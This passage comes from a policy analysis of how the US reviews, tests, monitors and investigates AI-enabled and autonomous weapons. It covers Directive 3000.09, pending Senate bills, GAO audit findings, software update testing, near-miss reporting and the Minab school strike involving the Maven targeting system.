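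4. Testers verify the hardware and software and try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The tests have to provide enough confidence that it will work as expected and that failures will be rare and limited in their effects.
5. Before fielding, the officials review the weapon again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the one for research. They now look for demonstrated results instead of plans, and for a completed legal review.

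DefenseScoop (2024) notes that the Pentagon also created a working group to help prepare these senior reviews.

Most weapons do not go to the three officials for review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. It also exempts supervised weapons that engage objects rather than people, if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, or protect deployed drones. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on design and testing.

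The hypothetical munition needs the senior review because it has an autonomous mode, even if a unit promises never to use it. A version without that mode would not need the review, which is reasonable from the standpoint of protecting civilians, provided that the mode has been removed and not just locked by a software licence. A manufacturer might also try to avoid the review by reviving the argument that the munition is semi-autonomous because its crew selects the targets by choosing "armoured vehicles" before launch.

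The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. A provision like this is hard to avoid in a war, but it is risky because urgency is most common at the start of a conflict, when crews have the least experience of the weapon and the enemy's behaviour is least familiar. A waiver that expired after, say, 90 days would let the army meet the emergency without making the exception permanent.

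The directive's standards are also loosely worded. Phrases like "appropriate levels" and "sufficient" confidence allow one policy to cover both a ship's gun and a munition, but they let reviewers accept almost any error rate. Because the directive is a departmental policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### The order to update the directive

President Trump has ordered such a rewrite. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and requires a further review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was still no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public standard. The Pentagon could issue a revision without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports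 that the latest public edition of the joint targeting doctrine dates from 2018, although the military has revised it at least twice since.

The memorandum gives reasons to expect either a looser or a stricter directive. It instructs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not mention human judgement, the directive's central requirement, and instead calls for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A munition launched on a commander's lawful order would be consistent with the chain of command even if nobody could recall it.

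The memorandum's stricter provisions require AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which many test programmes do not try to establish. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that would be hard to meet for a munition that flies without a radio link. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and verification within 120 days, by 3 October, and a plan that should include a test range for national security AI if Congress provides the money.

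"Assurance" has a second meaning in the memorandum. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers against a supplier who withdraws a tool or alters it without notice in the middle of an operation. But a weapon can be available to its users and still misidentify buses as tanks, so evidence that a system will stay available shouldn't count as evidence that it is safe.

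A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that American forces depend on allies for bases and overflight rights, and could lose both after one bad accident. An enemy therefore has a motive to cause such an accident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. If he is right, a weapon's vulnerability to spoofing is a military liability as well as a danger to civilians, which gives commanders their own reasons to want it tested. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the current directive does not cover.

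### The Senate committee's draft

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the yearly law that sets military policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of such technology. It would also write the directive's review process into law. Autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

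- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, other international law and the rules of engagement.

The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure these systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The draft would also set up a repository of incidents.

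Much of this comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) makes the vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" somewhat more specific by sorting systems into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk to human life if they failed to act as designed, and Level 2 covers those that would pose moderate to high risk. The bill also sorts other AI capabilities into two levels, so it applies to software like Maven as well as to weapons. The invented munition belongs in Level 2 whichever setting the crew chooses.

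Qualifying phrases could weaken such requirements a good deal. The text of S. 4682 published by the U.S. Congress has closely matching clauses, but they apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Operators must be able to supervise and intervene "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a munition with no radio receiver and then argue that the design made intervention inappropriate. A better rule would require a radio link unless the reviewers agree in writing that the weapon is safe without one.

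The fail-safe clause in S. 4682 is technically flawed because it calls for manual control when a system is jammed, and jamming cuts the operator off from a munition in flight. For such a weapon, the rule should instead require a safe default. The requirement for records of "logic" also needs interpretation, because a neural network does not produce a list of reasons. Before impact, a munition could instead transmit the image it acted on, the recogniser's score and the software version.

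The draft would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A program that launched nuclear missiles by itself would clearly break this rule, but it is less clear whether a president who fires on a language model's recommendation has used AI "for" the decision. The draft does not ban AI in choosing nuclear targets, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. That bill also reaches suppliers, because its definitions cover contracts to train, fine-tune or host a model for the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2026).

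Other members of Congress have also proposed rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require human oversight, with some exceptions, whenever the armed forces use force with autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that a bill by Senator Peter Welch would require the Pentagon to assess the risks of its AI systems and report them to Congress. The act for 2026, already in force, requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the legal research group LawAI.

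The Senate draft's prospects are uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, reports that the committee approved it by 18 votes to 9. A motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, and the Senate has not taken up the bill since. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Staff of the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* indicates that they were still working on it in late November. Without an agreed text, it was still unclear whether the autonomy provisions would survive.

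Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a final act by 3 January 2027, but the effort could still continue. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, whose bill supplied much of the text, is in line to chair the Senate committee. In October, the Center for American Progress urged legislators in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to include strong guardrails in this year's act, which would avoid waiting for the next Congress.

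### Who checks the checkers

Under the directive, the officials who approve a weapon work for the same secretary who wants it fielded quickly. They may be conscientious, but their careers depend on him. Congress responded to this problem in 1983 by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director approves the test plans of major programmes and reports on the results to both the secretary and Congress. The director generally can't veto a programme, though the reports can embarrass it.

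The administration's budget request for 2027 would cut this office's money by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The same request would raise total defence authorisations by about 28 per cent over 2026, by Greenberg Traurig's figures. More weapons would need testing, and far fewer people would be available to judge the tests. Individual programmes usually pay for their own test flights, so the munition might still complete its 2,995. But somebody independent has to check whether those flights included snow and whether the operators knew that errors were coming, and a smaller office will do this for fewer weapons.

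The Senate draft of the authorisation act would give the office new duties, but the money for them would have to come from a separate appropriations bill. If Congress passed the duties and accepted the cut, the law would require an independent check that hardly anyone was available to carry out.

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, would strengthen outside checks. It would in effect give the director a veto, because the Pentagon could not field an autonomous weapon covered by the bill until the director had certified it. Each review would include an independent red team that attacks the weapon with jamming, spoofing and other manipulation. This answers the main weakness of the directive, but an underfunded office could let weapons pile up waiting for certification, or certify them without looking closely.

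*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, proposes moving certification earlier, to before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a standard "model card" listing its assessments, representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. That is right about training data and opacity, but less so about operators, because an army can still change their time limits, screens and training. Certification before the contract also can't cover the finished weapon, because the contractor hasn't built it yet. It would be useful as a first check, but the finished weapon would need a later one.

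Independence alone does not guarantee a good review. An independent adviser accepted the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft with many of its hazards unresolved. A reviewer also needs enough time and expertise to find faults, and protection from dismissal for reporting them.

### Ten projects out of more than 300

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how closely the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines and published its findings on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* carries an NPR account of them.

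GAO auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool. The projects included software to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. The auditors asked about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum. The tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

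Most of the ten had at least begun to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets are not binding, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them to NPR as "a memo".

Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. If the GAO picked the ten at random, finding the problem in four of them would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. If it picked them for another reason, such as their importance or officials' willingness to talk, even that range does not apply.

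Four of the ten projects surveyed had requirements that were inconsistent with the tenets, and nothing in the process had corrected this by the time the auditors asked. This suggests that such inconsistencies are not rare. If only one project in ten had them, a random sample of ten would contain four or more such projects about 1 time in 80.

The answers are weak evidence of how dangerous the programs are. Requirements can omit the tenets in a safe logistics program or repeat them word for word in a contract for a bad weapon. The officials were also describing their own projects, which gave them a reason to sound careful. The six who reported risks may even be running the better programs, because testing is meant to find risks, so a reviewer should examine the other four at least as closely.

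The finding on staff does not depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts in the division that helps teach its workforce about responsible AI. By February 2026 only three were filled, about one person for every hundred projects, and the GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Several officials in the survey said better access to people who know the guidelines would help them. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and to define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly, but had done neither by 22 October.

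### Secrecy and speed

Congressional committees and auditors with the right clearances already handle secrets of the same kind as a weapon's test results. The usual objection to outside review, that it would expose the weapon's weaknesses to the enemy, is therefore a weak reason to keep those results from them.

Even the public could learn how often reviewers refuse a weapon. Suppose the Pentagon announced that, of eight autonomous weapons in one year, it had approved five, refused one and waived the review for two. Those numbers would be of very little use to an enemy, but they would let a legislator ask why two weapons had skipped the review. Congress already receives something similar under a law that DefenseScoop described while it was still a bill. The law requires annual reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the text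 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement ends on 31 December 2029, when such weapons may be becoming common.

The other objection is that review takes time. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth complained of committee cycles "measured in months and years" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". His newest project, a headquarters for drones and other uncrewed weapons, has a tight schedule. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners want it to have its own buying powers, and they wrote that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing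 AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress's support for the command is uncertain.

A command that both buys weapons and is responsible for their rapid use has a strong incentive to seek quick approvals. The case for having someone outside the command give final approval is therefore stronger than it is for an ordinary programme office, which at least has to hand the weapon over to a separate user.

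Hegseth has a point about committees. Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition needs six months of tests, the lawyers need two weeks to read the results, and the papers then wait three months for signatures. Requiring officials to decide within two weeks would save two and a half months and lose no evidence. Cutting the tests to three months would save about the same time but leave the lawyers with half the evidence. The ten-day limit on legal reviews of counter-drone weapons also saves time without losing evidence, as long as the ten days start only when the lawyers have what they need.

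Lawyers and testers can also join the programme at the design stage and ask for a recording device or an abort link while it is still cheap to add. But a reviewer who has spent two years helping to design a weapon may struggle to reject it at the end. The army could avoid this by having one team advise the programme and another, which has never worked on it, make the final decision.

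## Monitoring, updates and investigation after fielding

A reviewer approves a weapon based on tests of one version of its software in certain conditions. If the army tested version 4 of the hypothetical munition's recogniser only over dry, open country, the results don't show how version 4 would perform over snow, or how version 5 would perform even over the same ground. The approval can also become outdated while the software stays the same, for example if the enemy disguises its tanks as farm lorries, families start using a quiet road, or lenses cloud after a winter in a damp store.

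An approval should name the version, list the operating conditions and give an expiry date. Somebody then has to keep checking that the weapon still matches what the reviewer approved.

### What to record for each engagement

Five items would let an investigator reconstruct most errors.

| Item | What the record should hold | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The images and data used, with their dates, and the position reading | Whether the information was current |
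| Version | The model, the other software, the map and the target database | Whether the approved version was in use |
| Recommendation | What the system flagged, its score and any warning on the screen | Whether the machine was wrong |
| Operator's action | Approval, refusal or abort, and the seconds it took | Whether she had a real chance to catch the error |
| Outcome | What the strike hit and how anyone knows, or "unknown" | Whether it was the right target |

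The army should keep the same record for requests that operators refused and for flights that ended without a strike, because nobody can calculate an error rate from the strikes alone. The munition destroys itself, so it has to transmit its part of the record before impact.

The crew's unit should review each day's records, since it will be the first to notice an unfamiliar type of bus. But units have reasons not to examine their own mistakes closely, so a test office outside the command should also receive every record and look for patterns that no single unit could see. If civilians die, someone who had no part in the strike should investigate.

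The army should set the triggers for suspension before the first launch, when nobody has a strike to defend. Suppose the permitted rate is 1 wrong strike in 1,000 flights. A munition exactly at that limit has an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrong strike in its first 200 flights, so a single one is weak evidence that the rate is higher than permitted. The chance of two or more is less than 2 per cent. The army might therefore stop flights in the conditions where a wrong strike occurred until someone has explained it, and suspend the whole fleet after two in 200 flights.

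Some failures justify suspending a system after a single case. If a munition strikes outside its area, the boundary software or the position reading has failed, and every other munition of that type may have the same fault. Soldiers may die if a system is suspended during a battle, so the army should decide beforehand what crews will use instead, such as the previous version or a setting that requires an operator to approve each strike.

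### When the model changes every two weeks

Armies at war have good reasons to update their models. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the think tank cep, reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that the targeting models in Delta, the country's command platform for identifying and engaging ground and air targets, are trained on real battlefield data. The paper gives no figure for how often new models reach the front, but an army that collects such data to keep up with a changing enemy may well want new versions often.

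Battlefield images are more realistic than anything from a test range, but they have to be labelled correctly. Suppose a munition hits a bus, nobody can inspect the wreck, and the strike is logged as "armoured vehicle destroyed". If developers train the system on that image, the next version learns to classify similar buses as armoured vehicles. Developers should add an image to the training set only after a person, or evidence from another source, has confirmed what it shows.

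Testing every version from scratch would be impractical if a new one came every two weeks. A limit of 1 wrong strike in 1,000 flights requires roughly 3,000 trials for each version, so testers would have to fly about 214 trials every day. Repeating the trials in five combinations of terrain and weather would take more than 1,000 a day. Even then, testers would finish each version on the day its replacement arrived, so crews would always be flying either an untested version or an outdated one.

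The army could release a new version only once every three months, which would reduce the number to about 33 trials a day. But if the enemy adopts a new camouflage in the first week, crews may have to fight for most of the quarter with a recogniser that misses many of the tanks.

Regression tests are much cheaper. Testers run each new version on a fixed library of recorded cases and check that it has not become worse. A computer can process 20,000 pictures of civilian vehicles quickly. Testers should look at the results for individual pictures as well as the total, because two versions may each mislabel ten vehicles, but if they are different vehicles, the crews' training on the old version's mistakes is out of date. The library holds only situations that somebody has already met, so regression tests do not show how a version handles new ones. Developers who see the results repeatedly will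 also end up tuning the model to the library.

Each update has to be compared with the version that went through full testing. If the rule instead allowed each version's error rate to be up to 10 per cent higher than its predecessor's, 26 updates in a year could make the error rate almost 12 times as high, even though every update passed.

Another way is to limit what may change, much as the FDA does when it agrees a change plan with the maker of a medical device. The army might allow retraining on new pictures of vehicles the recogniser already covers, but require full tests for a new class of target or any change to the software that enforces the boundary. That keeps the proofs about the boundary valid, but it would also delay the most urgent changes. If an enemy began moving troops in civilian lorries, the army would need a new target class quickly, and the rule would require full tests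 first. Even permitted retraining can affect how the recogniser classifies other vehicles.

In a staged release, a few crews get the new version first, with an operator approving each strike, and others follow if the records look good. This limits how many wrong strikes a bad update can cause, but the people living under those first flights bear the risk that the update is faulty. A safer first stage is to run the new model on unarmed reconnaissance drones and record where its labels differ from the approved model's. If the drones film 800 civilian vehicles a day, it will take about eight days to reach the 5,990 needed to support an error rate of 1 in 2,000. Many of those vehicles will be on the same roads in the same weather, so they are weaker evidence than 5,990 independent sightings would be, and someone still has to establish what each vehicle was.

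An army could reasonably combine all of these. Developers might retrain every two weeks, try each version on the library and the drones, and release one fully tested version a quarter. An urgent update between releases would go only to crews whose operators approve each strike. Crews using the no-approval setting would get it only after it passed the full tests.

### The Pentagon's software rules since September

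A Pentagon instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), Pentagon components must verify before deployment that an AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks, and have someone continuously monitor those benchmarks once it is in use. A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions.

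The instruction, as quoted by MeriTalk, also requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". The record goes into an evidence package comparable to a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components), so that officials can assess risks and trace AI-driven parts.

If a dataset turns out to be corrupted, officials could use this to find the software that depended on it. But the wording seems aimed mainly at AI tools that help programmers write and test code, and it is less clear how far it covers a recogniser trained for a weapon. The record would also not include which version flew on a given day, what the operator saw or what the munition hit. An army needs a separate engagement record for that, linked to this one. Someone also has to do the continuous monitoring, and three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey did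 not know whether anyone would.

### Near misses

Civil aviation learns a great deal from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the American aviation regulator. A pilot who lined up with the wrong runway and noticed in time can report it, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lesson. The regulator does not use these reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

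For the munition, an obvious near miss is when the operator refuses a request to strike a civilian vehicle. Under the short safety case, crews should see about one wrong request per 100 flights when the tanks are there. At that rate, they would see ten or more in 300 flights only about one time in 1,000, so if they do, the recogniser or the conditions have probably changed. An operator who refuses nine in ten wrong requests produces nine warnings for every wrong strike, and software can count these refusals.

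People still have to report what logs don't record, for example that an operator nearly approved a strike because two screens used the same colour for different things. She will not report it if her commander can punish her for it. The reports should go to a body outside her chain of command, and operators should be protected from punishment for honest mistakes that hurt nobody. That protection can't extend to a strike that killed civilians, because such a strike may be evidence of a crime. The reports can't show how often near misses happen, since nobody knows how many go unreported. The incident repository in the Senate's defence bill could hold both logs and reports if Congress keeps it.

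Secrecy makes sharing safety reports harder than in aviation, where an airline can tell all its competitors about a confusing runway. An army can share a list of the vehicles its munition misidentifies only with the crews that use the munition and with allies that have the same recogniser. In a small unit, readers may also be able to work out who wrote a report even if the name is removed.

### Outcomes on enemy-held ground

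Most strikes land where the attacker cannot go. Video from above may show that a vehicle burned, but seldom who was inside.

Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on the wrong target, and can establish the outcome of 300. If those 300 are typical, it will find 15 wrong strikes. If it then counts the other 700 as successes, it will report an error rate of 1.5 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent. Dividing 15 by 300 gives the true rate, but only because the sample was typical. In practice, the easiest strikes to check may be those near the army's own lines or in open country, where fewer civilians live. It is more honest to report unknown outcomes separately and use outside evidence to reduce their number. Aid workers and residents can often supply a place and a time, which an officer with access to the secret records can match to a strike.

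### The strike on the school in Minab

The attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is an important recent test of whether a military can investigate such an error and learn from it. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They say two American Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds. As of late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

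The exact death toll is not established. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), which also mentions an internet blackout. An early Iranian announcement gave at least 110 dead pupils but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. The local prosecutor later listed 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to *Do not forget Minab* in the Tehran Times, an outlet close to the Iranian state. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the official figures because no independent source had confirmed them. Caution about the exact number is fair, but American officials' accounts leave little doubt that more than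 100 children died.

The immediate cause, the outdated record that listed the site as military, is fairly well established. Satellite images had shown separate walls and entrances by 2017 and play markings on the ground in 2018. Officials told the Los Angeles Times about a series of missed opportunities, saying that the administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to check targets, and that the specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Lawfare says that US forces have often studied a site's daily "pattern of life" before an attack. Doing so here would very likely have shown children arriving.

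The role of AI is less clear. Staff entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials say some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. They could both be right if the software worked as designed but staff expected it to catch errors it was not designed to catch.

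It is not established that any AI model identified the school as a target. Küsters and Conradie write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude did so within Maven. They cite a Substack post and a *Guardian* article whose headline suggests that AI was wrongly blamed, and the officials' account contains no such finding. Public accounts also do not show whether a person looked at a recent image of the site, or for how long, which investigators could determine within an hour from a good engagement record.

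Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging but hard to assess without knowing how many it missed. Testers could measure this by planting outdated records among good ones. Staff who wrongly expected Maven to find stale records before may now check even less. A simpler rule would help however well the new function works. The software could block any target without a recent image until a named person has signed for it. According to NDTV, several targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported within days of the strike that the school had a website.

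### How the investigation has gone

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the inquiry. That gave it some independence, although Central Command appointed him. The officials' account suggests that the inquiry looked for causes throughout the system, as a safety investigation should, rather than for one culprit.

As of late November, there was no sign that the findings had been made public. Within a week of the strike, American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, and officials said in September that the full inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*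 reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might never start. A fixed date would work better.

Delay matters for safety as well as for justice. Civil aviation investigators issue urgent warnings long before they finish a report, because other aircraft are still flying with the same part. US forces went on to strike thousands more targets in the month after Minab. A one-page order to recheck every target with an old record would have revealed nothing about who was at fault there, but it is not publicly known whether anyone issued one.

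### The civilian-harm programme

After a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm. Hegseth has since dismantled most of it. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that several teams lost about 90 per cent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, and that the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one.

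If a review took an hour, one specialist working a 40-hour week would need 25 weeks to review the 1,000 targets of the war's first day, and ten specialists would need two and a half weeks. The reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and planners also chose not to involve the group. The officials could not tell whether a review would have saved the school, but someone whose job was to look for civilians would at least have seen the site.

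The policy still exists, although the staff are gone. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 contains new material on reducing civilian harm, and Central Command held a symposium on the subject in October, but neither replaces the people who would check a target list.

### Who answers for an error

Commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use, but guilt also depends on what each person knew and could have done, and records are the best evidence of that.

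Suppose the munition hits a bus. If the record shows that the crew launched it over a village, outside the approved conditions, the crew and whoever gave the order must answer for it. If the operator approved the strike in three seconds, investigators should find out how many requests she had waiting and who set that pace. If the maker knew that the recogniser mistook this type of bus for a tank and left that out of its test report, the maker bears much of the blame. If everyone followed the rules and the strike was one of the rare errors allowed for in the approved error rate, the officials who accepted that rate should answer for it, not the crew.

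Investigators who rely on logs can also misplace blame, because logs record an operator's click to the second but may omit a commander's spoken demand for speed. In Minab, the order for a huge first day of strikes and the staff cuts seem to have mattered most, but neither would appear in a target's file. The records should therefore include deadlines, staffing and any request for more time.

Makers and armies should specify in the contract who has to detect outdated data, and they should tell users. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that staff who use such tools often understand the arrangement differently. Even if a court held Palantir to its contract, analysts could still be relying on a check that nobody had promised to make.

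Outsiders have begun to judge the strike without the American records. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A court in Tehran has heard a claim by the victims' families, according to the Tehran Times article *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The United States did not appear, and a court in the attacked country is hardly neutral. The Pentagon is withholding the files that would show who knew the building was a school, so nobody outside can test the accusation or the defence. An independent body with the right clearances should hold a sealed copy of such files from the day of a strike, so that the command under investigation cannot lose them or decide alone who sees them.
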